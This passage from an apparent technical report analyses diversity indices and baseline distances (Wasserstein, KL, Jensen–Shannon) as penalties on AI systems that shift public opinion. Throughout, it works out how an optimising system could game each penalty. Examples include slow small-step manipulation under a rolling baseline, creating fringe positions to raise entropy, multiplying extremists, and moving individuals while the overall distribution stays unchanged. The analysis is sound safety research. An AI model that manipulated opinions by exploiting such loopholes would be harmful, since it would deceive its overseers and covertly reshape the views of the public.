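Moving a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of people from position $j$ to position $i$ raises entropy by $\varepsilon\ln(p_j/p_i)$ and the Gini–Simpson index by $2\varepsilon(p_j-p_i)$. A system rewarded for either index therefore gains by moving people from common answers to rare ones, whatever the merits of the answers, until all are equally common, as in the "even" distribution on the five-point scale.

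The indices differ most when a position has almost no supporters. As $p_i$ approaches zero, the derivative of entropy grows without limit, so entropy gives the largest reward per person for creating positions that nobody held before. This matters if the survey lets people answer in their own words, because new positions can then appear.

Suppose the system persuades one person in a million to abandon a mild "disagree" in the "start" distribution. If this person becomes a strong supporter, entropy rises by 1.39 times the fraction moved. If the person instead adopts a theory that nobody has believed before, entropy rises by 13.9 times the fraction, ten times as much. The Gini–Simpson index rises by 0.6 times the fraction in the first case and 0.8 times in the second, only a third more.

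The difference is also large for whole groups. If the system broke up the 40 percent who disagree into 40 new factions of 1 percent each, entropy would double from 1.47 to 2.95, while the Gini–Simpson index would rise only from 0.74 to 0.90. (Entropy also depends on how many bins the designer uses and on the sample size, which are problems of measurement.)

Simpson diversity is safer to reward than entropy. $D_0$, the number of positions with at least one supporter, is the riskiest Hill number to reward, because a position with a single supporter raises it as much as one with millions.

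### Distance and similarity between positions

In 1982, the statistician C. R. Rao proposed an index that includes the distance $d_{ij}$ between each pair of positions:

$$Q=\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

This is the average distance between two people picked at random. If all different answers are a distance of 1 apart, $Q$ is the Gini–Simpson index. If $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between the answers, $Q$ is the average gap used earlier to compare forms of penalty. With squared distance it becomes

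$$\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,(i-j)^2=2\sum_i p_i\,i^2-2\mu^2=2\sigma^2$$

which is twice the variance. Rao's index now distinguishes "rearranged" from "start", but it has stopped being a measure of variety and become a measure of spread. A designer who rewarded it in order to protect minority views would be rewarding the system for producing "split", where the index is highest and three of the five answers have no supporters.

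Leaving the steps unsquared doesn't help, because the average gap is also highest in "split". Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, prove more generally that the distribution that maximizes Rao's index may leave some categories empty.

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold start from similarity instead of distance. They give each pair of positions a similarity $Z_{ij}$, usually between 0 for nothing in common and 1 for identical. A position's "ordinariness" is the average similarity between it and the opinion of a random person, or $(Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$. Their index is

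$$D_q^Z=\Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

where the sum covers only positions that have supporters. If different positions have nothing in common, the formula gives the ordinary Hill numbers. At $q=2$ it is one divided by the average similarity between two random people.

A common choice is $Z_{ij}=e^{-u\,d_{ij}}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance and $u$ is what *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) describes as a scaling factor. On an opinion scale, $u$ strongly affects the ranking. Neighbouring answers are 37 percent similar at $u=1$ and 90 percent similar at $u=0.1$.

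| Distribution | $D_2$ | Rao, squared distance | $D_2^Z$, $u=1$ | $D_2^Z$, $u=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, mirror | 3.85 | 2.90 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| rearranged | 3.85 | 5.22 | 2.66 | 1.18 |
| even | 5.00 | 4.00 | 2.78 | 1.17 |
| split | 2.00 | 8.00 | 1.96 | 1.20 |
| agreement | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At $u=1$ the index gives a sensible ranking for a measure of variety. "Rearranged" scores higher than "start" because its people are further apart, and "split" scores low because it has only two opinions. At $u=0.1$ "split" scores highest. It overtakes "even" once neighbouring answers are more than about 71 percent similar.

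Leinster and Meckes prove that some distribution always maximizes the index for every $q$ at once, so the choice of $q$ doesn't affect which distribution a reward would ultimately lead to, but the choice of $u$ does. At $u=1$, the maximizing distribution has about 26 percent of people at each end and 16 percent at each of the three answers between. At $u=0.1$, it has about 44 percent at each end and 4 percent at each of the others.

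The index can even favour eliminating a position. On a three-point scale where neutral counts as fully similar to both yes and no, the index is highest when nobody is neutral. Leinster and Meckes defend such results with the example of a forest that has one oak species and eleven pine species. If one pine species disappears and the other trees fill the space, the forest is less dominated by pine and arguably more diverse. But on an opinion scale, the centre is the position most similar to all the others, so rewarding diversity may reduce the number of moderates.

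### Homogeneity in the output of language models

The main reason to protect diversity from AI is that people who consult the same few language models may come to write and think alike. Much of the evidence is about what models write, which may differ from what their users believe.

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers, an effect they named the "Artificial Hivemind". They asked each of 25 models 50 times for metaphors about time and reported just two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

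In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and had another model label the metaphors. About 80 percent of the 750 replies included the river, and the other metaphors were each rare, with no second cluster. The effective number of metaphors, $e^H$, was 6.23. But 132 replies listed several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave just one, the effective number was 1.86. The index therefore depends heavily on whether every metaphor in a list counts as an idea.

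Jiang and colleagues also compared embeddings, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. They treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and about 61 percent of pairs of replies to the same prompt exceeded it, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because they answered the same question in a similar style. The convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. People also reuse familiar metaphors, such as time as a river, and neither study has a human comparison to show whether models converge more than people do.

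Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one embedding measure of diversity, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. A system rewarded on the embedding measure could probably get most of its reward by varying its wording.

Models' answers may also be becoming more varied. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) breaks models' answers into separate claims, groups equivalent claims and calculates $e^H$. By this measure, diversity has generally increased over time, and it is higher when models can look up documents.

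### Evidence from people who use AI

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a model trained on human feedback reduced the variety of content across different people's texts. They attributed the effect to the text the model contributed.

An assistant can also influence writers beyond the words they accept. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about the effects of social media with an assistant based on GPT-3. A topic was much more likely to appear in an essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for suggestions the writer had accepted directly. People who use the same assistant could therefore write about the same topics. The 19 writers the researchers interviewed had not noticed the AI's influence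 and felt in full control of their writing. However, the researchers had designed the assistant to be opinionated, so an ordinary one may have a weaker effect.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that human posts in online discussions were more varied when AI agents took part. The average similarity between human posts in a thread was 0.40 without AI agents and 0.30 or 0.31 with them, depending on the type of agent. One minus this similarity is essentially Rao's index, so diversity rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. People in human-only threads kept returning to subjects such as Friendsgiving and football, while those in mixed threads talked more about games, films and other holidays.

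These findings are compatible, because diversity within a conversation differs from diversity across a population. If the same AI agent introduces the same ten subjects in every thread, each thread becomes more varied while the threads become more alike. The same caution applies to *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot with 29 participants. Those who had to use AI considered a wider range of perspectives than those who couldn't use it, by 1.13 standard deviations, but they may all have considered the same ones.

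Direct evidence about opinions is more limited, and it doesn't show that they are narrowing in general. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth with one another. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 in the polls, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03, $p=0.71$). However, this gap is not a diversity index, and it could stay the same even if opinions within each party converged.

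*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) measures the average distance between a participant's stance and those of the others in the group, which is closer to Rao's measure. How often participants used AI writing suggestions was not significantly correlated with the change in this distance (−0.05 among 182 people and 0.10 among 188).

The experiment in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests how opinions could still narrow. People facing moral decisions conformed to an AI recommendation that came with reasons about as often as to a human majority. People under pressure from others gave different answers in public and in private, while those who had read the AI's reasons seemed to change their minds in private too. If most people asked the same model the same moral question, this kind of influence would reduce diversity.

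Survey data may contain AI output. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), respondents suspected of using a language model answered six of nine opinion questions differently from everyone else, although careless clicking could explain the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small attempt to collect human metaphors because they suspected models had written most of them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which model-generated survey answers matched human averages but varied too little. An online survey could therefore show a fall in diversity even if nobody's opinion had changed.

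### Diversity when one answer is well supported

Suppose half the public believes a false rumour and an AI system gradually persuades them that it is false. Entropy falls from 0.693 to zero, so a penalty on lost diversity discourages the correction, as a distance penalty does. But the diversity penalty discourages the last conversions most. Reducing the believers from 50 to 49 percent of the public lowers entropy by 0.0002, while converting the last 1 percent lowers it by 0.056, or 280 times as much. For the Gini–Simpson index, the ratio is about 100.

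The strongest reason not to treat diversity as good in itself is that convergence can reflect good evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions with the help of a panel of AI advisers. When all five advisers agreed, they were highly accurate, and so were the people who followed them. A nearly even split made good decisions harder. With three advisers, though, people's accuracy improved in most cases whether or not the advisers agreed. The narrower partisan gap after the deliberative polls may also be a sign that discussion works.

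The reason to protect diversity is that the consensus may be wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which people trust models too much and models learn from the people they have influenced, until a population is confident of something false. In its simulations, diversity falls before the false belief becomes entrenched, so a diversity index could serve as an early warning. The paper also reports that conceptual diversity fell in real chatbot conversations around the release of new model versions, which it presents as partial support. However, the concepts that people discuss with a chatbot are only a rough guide to their opinions.

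*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues more broadly that a few dominant commercial models could restrict the development of diverse viewpoints. In a summary for the University of Southern California, Grimmett describes the danger as losing collective wisdom and the ability to adapt. By this reasoning, minority opinions are worth keeping even when they are probably wrong, because circumstances change and majorities make mistakes.

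A designer could apply the penalty to questions of value, such as whether a tax is fair, and exempt factual questions with a well-supported answer. This seems right for the false rumour. But somebody has to decide which answers are well supported, and during a lock-in, a false belief would appear well supported.

Another option is to apply the penalty only when diversity falls below a low minimum. On a yes-or-no question, a minimum of 1.1 for $D_2$ would let a system persuade people freely until about 95 percent of them agreed. This would permit most corrections of a widespread error and still preserve some dissent in case the majority was mistaken. However, it would also give the system a reason to leave nearly 5 percent of people believing the rumour.

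## Wasserstein and KL distance from a baseline

Polarization and diversity indices score each distribution on its own, and most give "start" and "mirror" the same score even though the majority has changed sides. A distance from a baseline compares two distributions. The two main candidates are the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people would have to move along the scale, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more or less common each opinion has become.

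Wasserstein and KL distance both detect the reversal in "mirror". But if the designers keep updating the baseline, an AI system can avoid almost all of a KL penalty by changing opinions slowly.

### Wasserstein distance

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. The effort of moving a share of the population along the scale is the share times the number of steps it moves. Computer scientists also call this the earth mover's distance, because the same calculation gives the least work needed to reshape one pile of soil into another.

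On a line, finding the least effort takes only a sum. Let $P_k$ be the share of people at position $k$ or below, and $B_k$ the same share in the baseline. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' answers with human ones on a ten-point scale, uses the formula

$$W_1(p,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}|P_k-B_k|$$

Each term is the net share that must cross the gap between positions $k$ and $k+1$. The cumulative shares at the first four answers are 20, 60, 80 and 90 percent in "start" and 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent in "mirror". The differences are 10, 40, 40 and 10 points, which add up to a distance of 1.0, or one step per person on average.

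The average answer also rises by one step between "start" and "mirror", because nobody needs to move down. In general, the distance is at least as large as the change in the average, so limiting the distance also limits how far a system can shift average opinion. Movements in opposite directions add to the distance instead of cancelling, so between "start" and "split" the distance is 1.1 even though the average changes by only 0.5.

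Lee and Sobel use the same distance for their bipolarization index, with a fully separated public in place of the baseline.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

KL divergence compares the two shares at each position as a ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{b_i}$$

In "mirror", "agree" is four times as common as in "start", which contributes $0.4\ln 4=0.555$. "Disagree" is a quarter as common, which contributes $0.1\ln\tfrac14=-0.139$. With the other answers included, the total is 0.485 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,p)$, which is usually a different number.

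Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, $m=\tfrac12(p+b)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,b)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,m)$$

Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) prefers this distance for comparing models with human judgments because it is symmetric and ranges from 0 to 1, while KL divergence has neither property. (The upper limit is 1 if the logarithms have base 2, as they do for this distance in the table.)

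| Distance from "start" | 1-Wasserstein | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,p)$ | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 1.0 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.40 |
| rearranged | 0.6 | 0.347 | 0.416 | 0.36 |
| agreement | 1.1 | 1.609 | infinite | 0.78 |
| split | 1.1 | 1.263 | infinite | 0.71 |
| even | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.22 |

The Wasserstein distance is the same for "agreement" and "split", so a penalty based on it would be as large for reconciling this public as for dividing it into two hostile camps. If the public were more polarized to begin with, reconciliation would incur the larger penalty. Aranda and colleagues prove that a distribution's distance to the nearest consensus and its distance to an even split between the ends add up to half the length of the scale, which is 2 steps here. For a country that starts out like "rearranged", the nearest consensus is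 1.5 steps away and "split" only 0.5, so the penalty would be three times as large for reaching consensus as for splitting evenly between the ends.

KL divergence is higher for "agreement" than for "split" even when the baseline is "start". It depends only on the share of people giving each answer, not on the order of the answers. If everyone adopts the same answer, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$ is $-\ln b_i$, where $b_i$ is that answer's baseline share. A consensus on "disagree" therefore scores 0.92, while a consensus on either "agree" or "strongly agree" scores 2.30, because each of those answers began with 10 percent. The Wasserstein distances are 1.7 for "agree" and 2.5 for "strongly agree".

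Neither distance accounts for the majority threshold. In a country divided 51 to 49, persuading 2 percent of people to move from "agree" to "disagree" could change the result of a referendum, but the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.04. Moving 40 percent of the public from mild to strong opposition would produce a distance ten times as large without changing any votes.

### Comparing language models with surveys

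Researchers have mostly used these distances to compare language models' answers with the public's. They give a model a multiple-choice survey question, treat the probabilities it assigns to the answers as an opinion distribution, and measure the distance between that distribution and the distribution of human answers.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) used the 1-Wasserstein distance because most survey answers have an order. If every human answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". KL divergence would rate the two models equally. The paper divided the distance by its maximum, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged these scores over questions from Pew Research Center polls.

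On most topics, the nine models tested agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to reduce this agreement. One model trained this way, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

Very different distributions can still get high scores. "Start" and "mirror", for example, have opposite majorities but would score 0.75. By comparison, text-davinci-003 scored 0.705 against American moderates, and the older model ada, which had no such training, scored 0.822. The comparison is rough because the models' scores average over questions with different numbers of answers.

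Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared a model's answers with people's on 2,556 questions from international surveys, measuring similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 percent. Among survey respondents, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of answers, but that does no harm here because these two have no natural order.

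Later studies differ on which distance to use:

- *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) keeps Santurkar and colleagues' score.
- *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which examines the models that score answers during training, uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones.
- *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian public opinion, relies mainly on Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which doesn't depend on order either.
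- *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances and their average.

The last of these studies counts "refused" as an answer when it computes the Jensen–Shannon distance. The Wasserstein distance needs a position for every answer, and "refused" has none, so Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out and compared them separately. An opinion penalty would have to treat people with no opinion similarly. If an AI system made a fifth of the people at every position lose interest in the question, the Wasserstein penalty would be zero because the distribution among the rest would be unchanged.

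*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects that the choice of distance can be arbitrary, that nobody has established what counts as a large distance, and that reversing the direction of KL divergence could change a study's conclusion. An example with "start" as the baseline confirms the last objection. Suppose strong supporters fall from 10 percent to 1 percent because nine in ten of them become neutral. The result is closer to "start" than "even" is under $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$ (0.085 against 0.139), but further away under $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,p)$ (0.156 against 0.139).

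### Training a model to match a distribution

These distances can also be part of a training objective. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict how 22 groups of Americans would answer survey questions. It minimized the KL divergence from the survey answers to the model's predictions, because this rises steeply when the model gives low probability to an answer that many people give. It then evaluated the models with the Wasserstein distance, so that a prediction one answer away from the truth would count as better than one at the opposite end of the scale.

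On questions from polls outside the training data, the trained models' predictions differed from public opinion by 0.094 to 0.106 on average. An uninformed guess that gave every answer the same probability differed by 0.178. Without the training, Llama-2-7B did worse than this guess with three of the four kinds of prompt tested.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller, 1-billion-parameter model on a similar task. On questions held back for testing, its average Wasserstein distance from survey answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 with training. Making the original model less confident, without changing how it ranked the answers, was alone enough to reduce the distance to 0.17. A model can therefore get much closer to a public with varied opinions just by being less confident. When Jo trained the model on open-ended questions from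 the game show *Family Feud*, it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

These experiments suggest that developers can train a model so that what it says approximately matches a chosen opinion distribution. But an opinion penalty has to control what the public thinks after talking to the model, which depends on people as well as on the model.

### Opinions that appear or die out

$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$ is infinite whenever somebody adopts an opinion that nobody held in the baseline, so using it as a penalty would prohibit new opinions. With "agreement" as the baseline, one person in a million moving to "agree" would make it infinite. $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,p)$ is infinite whenever an opinion from the baseline disappears, as happens in "agreement" and "split" when the baseline is "start", so it would prohibit the complete loss of existing opinions.

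The second version protects minorities only weakly in practice because the logarithm grows so slowly. If the system reduces strong supporters from 10 percent to 1 percent and every other group grows in proportion, the divergence is only 0.14. Reducing them to one person in a million would practically eliminate the group, but the penalty would still be a moderate 1.06, about twice the figure for "mirror".

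If an opinion had nearly died out, a survey of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss the few who still held it, and the estimated KL penalty would be infinite. Designers can avoid this by adding a small number of imaginary respondents to each answer, but that number then determines how large the penalty is when an opinion dies out. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which includes every opinion found in either.

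### Where each penalty directs an optimizer

The Wasserstein distance can be the same for a few long moves as for many short ones. If everybody starts at "strongly disagree", moving 1 percent of people four steps, to "strongly agree", gives a distance of 0.04, and so does moving 4 percent of people one step. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares the length of each move, is $0.01\times4^2=0.16$ in the first case and $0.04\times1^2=0.04$ in the second. Penalizing a system this way would favor small shifts in many people over large shifts in a few, which may be gentler on each person but could still decide a close vote.

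The squared version doesn't reliably detect long moves in a mixed population. If 1 percent of people in "start" go from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the squared distance is 0.04, not 0.16. The same new shares could result from 1 percent of the population moving down one step from each of the four higher positions, and the distance is always calculated from the set of moves with the smallest total squared movement. The squared version does distinguish "agreement" from "split", which are 1.7 and 2.1 from "start".

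KL divergence depends on the sizes of the groups involved, not on how far people move. In "start", moving 1 percent of people from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" gives a KL divergence of 0.0008. Moving 4 percent from "disagree" to neutral gives 0.0058, more than seven times as much, although both changes have the same Wasserstein distance.

The difference becomes clearer when a system gains something from changing opinions. Suppose people with extreme views are more engaged, so the system's reward equals the share of people at the two ends, minus $\beta$ times the penalty. Under a KL penalty, the best distribution is

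$$p_i\propto b_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for a person at position $i$, which is 1 at the ends and 0 elsewhere. Each old share grows by a factor that depends on the reward, and then all the shares are scaled to add up to 1.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) discusses the same solution for language models, which developers often train with a KL penalty that keeps their answers close to those of an earlier version. It points out that such training only reweights answers the original model could already give. By the same algebra, a KL penalty on opinions would neither create new positions nor eliminate old ones. That is reassuring, but the penalty can still allow a lot of harm. With $\beta=0.8$, "start" becomes roughly (40, 23, 11, 6, 20), and the share of extremists doubles from 30 to 60 percent.

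Under a 1-Wasserstein penalty with the same weight, moving a person one step to an extreme adds 1 to the reward and 0.8 to the penalty, so the system moves everyone who holds a mild view. Moving a neutral person two steps adds 1.6 to the penalty, so the system leaves neutral people alone. The result is (60, 0, 20, 0, 20). This has even more extremists, but once the penalty's weight exceeds the reward, the system abruptly stops moving anyone. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=1.1$, it would still raise the share of extremists to about 52 percent.

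A designer who can estimate how much a system gains from each conversion could therefore use a Wasserstein penalty to remove the incentive to convert people completely, while a KL penalty only weakens it. But if the designer underestimates the gain, the Wasserstein penalty can fail all at once.

### Many small steps

For small changes, KL divergence is roughly quadratic. If the share at position $i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

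$$\mathrm{KL}(b+\delta\,\|\,b)\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{b_i}$$

Halving a change divides the KL divergence by about four, so with a rolling baseline, making the change in two halves gives only about half the total penalty. A system can exploit this by shifting opinions in small steps. Moving 20 percent of the "start" population from "disagree" to neutral gives a KL penalty of 0.139 if it happens at once. If it happens in twenty steps of 1 percent, and the designers update the baseline after each one, the penalties add up to only 0.007. With enough steps, the total can be arbitrarily small.

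The 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.2 either way, because each of the twenty steps adds 0.01. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is also 0.2 both times in this example, because each person still moves only once, by one step. On a continuous scale, the squared distance would have the same weakness as KL divergence, because a person's long move could be split into many short ones.

Updating the baseline also lets a system repeat the calculation that doubled the share of extremists. If it optimizes each period separately, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.8$ allows the same multiplication every time, and after five periods more than 99 percent of people would be at one end or the other. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* describes KL-penalized training of language models as keeping the reference model fixed, which prevents this drift. The drift is harder to avoid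 with an opinion penalty because there are good reasons to update its baseline.

Using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, closes most of the loophole. When the system makes the same 20 percent shift in twenty steps instead of one, the total divergence falls from 0.034 to about 0.0017, while the total distance rises slightly. With a rolling baseline, a penalty based on the divergence therefore barely penalizes slow manipulation, and one based on the distance still does. Papers on survey alignment sometimes treat the choice between the two as a technical detail, which is mostly right when comparing two fixed distributions.

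However, measures that penalize small steps also penalize noise. A distance can't be negative, so random errors in surveys never cancel out. If two surveys of 1,000 people each sample a public that matches "start", the Wasserstein distance between their results will be about 0.06 on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. With a new survey every month and a rolling baseline, these errors would add up to about 0.7 in a year, more than the penalty for turning "start" into "even". For KL divergence, the total would be about 0.05.

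Suh and colleagues resampled human respondents to estimate how much of this error their comparison contained. Sampling variation alone produced an average distance of 0.031, a third of the distance between their best model and the public.

Updating the baseline less often helps with both problems. If the designers compare each survey with one from several years earlier, slow manipulation has time to become a large change, and the noise enters only once per comparison. But the penalty then also covers more of the changes people would have made anyway.

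### The same distribution with different people

A distance of zero means that the shares haven't changed, but individual people may still have changed their answers. Suppose a chatbot answers the policy question at random, in the same proportions as "start", and everybody adopts the answer they receive. In a large population the distribution stays the same, so every distance from the baseline is zero. But 74 percent of people now give a different answer, and the average person has moved 1.3 steps. A model that perfectly matches the public in a survey-alignment study could have this effect.

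Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, found the same problem in a model of recommender systems. If the system sticks with its first recommendation, each person ends up between their initial opinion and that recommendation, as in the earlier model of reactive users, and $\eta$ is again the weight of the initial opinion. In one example, initial opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the initial and final distributions is then

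$$W_2^2=\sigma^2\left(1-\sqrt{\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2}\right)^2$$

while the average squared change in a person's opinion is $2(1-\eta)^2\sigma^2$. With $\eta=0.2$, the first is $0.03\sigma^2$ and the second $1.28\sigma^2$, about 42 times as large. When $\eta$ is zero, the distribution doesn't change at all, but each person's final opinion is unrelated to their first.

They also simulated recommenders that occasionally try new content. When people were only weakly attached to their initial opinions, the settings with the largest individual changes tended to have the smallest changes in the opinion distribution. This pattern faded as attachment increased. The simulated users don't influence one another, and a real recommender would rarely match its content to public opinion so closely, so the exact figures matter less than the general warning that even a perfectly accurate exit poll could miss a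 large effect on individual voters.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that could produce the new opinion shares, so people may have moved much further on average. A designer who wants to penalize actual movement has to interview the same people before and after, or estimate each person's opinion separately.

Carroll and colleagues took the second approach with their simulated users, and they note that designers could easily replace their engagement-based distance with another. If the estimates give a probability for each possible opinion, KL or Wasserstein distance would work for a single person as well as for a population. Two people who swapped opinions would then both add to the penalty instead of cancelling out.

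Another option is to compare content instead of opinions. For each topic, *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Borgs et al., 2025) calculates the 1-Wasserstein distance between the political slant of the news a user has read and the slant of the articles a recommender offers. If a user has read articles at −2 and −1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the recommended articles are at −1 and 0, the distance is 1. A designer could penalize large distances to stop a recommender from pulling people away from their own views, but this would also discourage showing them opposing views.

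## How answer scales and bins change the result

Almost every figure so far depends on the convention that people choose among five equally spaced answers. Spacing the answers differently, or sorting opinions into more or fewer bins, can change which of two publics counts as more polarized even if nobody changes their mind. Finer bins also leave fewer respondents in each, which makes some indices depend almost as much on the size of the survey as on the public's opinions.

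### When the steps are unequal

Suppose half of one population strongly disagrees with a policy and the other half is neutral. In a second population, half agree and half strongly agree. With the answers numbered 1 to 5, the variance is 1 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. If the answers are numbered 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 instead, the variances are 0.25 and 2.25, so the second population now looks far more divided.

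Both numberings keep the answers in order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either. The second could be better if, for example, people who strongly agree would go to prison for the policy while the other answers differ mostly in tone.

Averages have the same problem. *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables* (Silber and Yalonetzky, 2021) shows this with a three-point scale. The distributions (40, 20, 40) and (20, 60, 20) both average 2 when the answers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, but they average 4.8 and 4.4 when the answers are numbered 1, 4 and 9.

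In some comparisons, the choice of numbers doesn't affect which average is higher. "Mirror" has a higher average than "start" under any numbering that keeps the answers in order, because fewer people are at or below each of the first four answers. But the tie between their variances depends on the numbering. With the numbers 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, the variance is 1.99 for "start" and 2.62 for "mirror". A penalty on increases in variance would then penalize the majority's move from opposition to support, but not the move back.

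The Wasserstein distance also depends on the spacing. If $g_k$ is the length of the step between answers $k$ and $k+1$, the formula becomes

$$W_1(p,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} g_k\,|P_k-B_k|$$

With equal steps, "agreement" and "split" are the same distance from "start". Changing only the two end steps, between the mild and strong answers on each side, breaks the tie in either direction:

| Length of each end step | "start" to "agreement" | "start" to "split" |
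|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

A designer who wants to discourage division more than reconciliation could therefore lengthen the steps at the ends of the answer scale. That may be a reasonable policy, but it is a value judgment about extreme opinions, and this kind of survey cannot confirm that the steps really are that long.

Entropy, the Gini–Simpson index, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence use only the shares, so no renumbering changes them.

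### Comparisons that hold for every spacing

Distributions of answers can be compared by spread using only the order of the answers, without assigning distances between them. In 2004, Allison and Foster proposed a way to do this for surveys in which people rate their own health. If two distributions have the same median answer and one has thicker tails on both sides, the one with thicker tails is a median-preserving spread of the other.

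*Inferring Inequality* (Abul Naga, Stapenhurst and Yalonetzky, 2021) states the conditions in terms of cumulative shares. The more spread-out distribution must have a larger share of people at or below each answer lower than the median. From the median upwards, it must have a smaller share at or below each answer except the last, where the share is always 100 percent. In the paper's example, 24 people choose among five answers, and the counts from lowest to highest are 3, 6, 8, 4 and 3. If the counts become 7, 4, 4, 2 and 7, the median is still the middle answer and both tails are thicker, so the second distribution is more spread out than the first.

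The mean absolute deviation from the median shows why the spacing no longer matters. To reach the median answer, people have to cross every step between it and their own answer. The people who cross step $k$ are always those on the smaller side of it, so the average journey is

$$M=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} g_k\,\min(P_k,\,1-P_k)$$

A median-preserving spread raises the share on the smaller side of every step. $M$ therefore rises however long or short the steps are.

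The formula also allows comparisons between distributions with different medians. The table shows the percentage of people on the smaller side of each step.

| Distribution | Strongly disagree / disagree | Disagree / neutral | Neutral / agree | Agree / strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| start | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| mirror | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| even | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
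| rearranged | 40 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If one row is at least as high as another in every column, no spacing can reverse their order. By this test, only the order of "start" and "mirror" depends on the spacing. All other pairs of examples rank the same way under any numbering that keeps the answers in order, at least when the measure is the mean absolute deviation.

Allison and Foster's own criterion leaves more pairs unranked because it only compares distributions with the same median. The median is "disagree" in "start" and neutral in "agreement", so the criterion can't rank the unanimous public in "agreement" as less spread out. Silber and Yalonetzky describe later work that extends the comparison to distributions with different medians.

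But when the stricter criterion is met, a designer can tell that the public has become more divided without choosing among the inequality indices that respect median-preserving spreads. Abul Naga and colleagues cite a proof by Kobus that all of these indices rank two distributions the same way when one is a median-preserving spread of the other.

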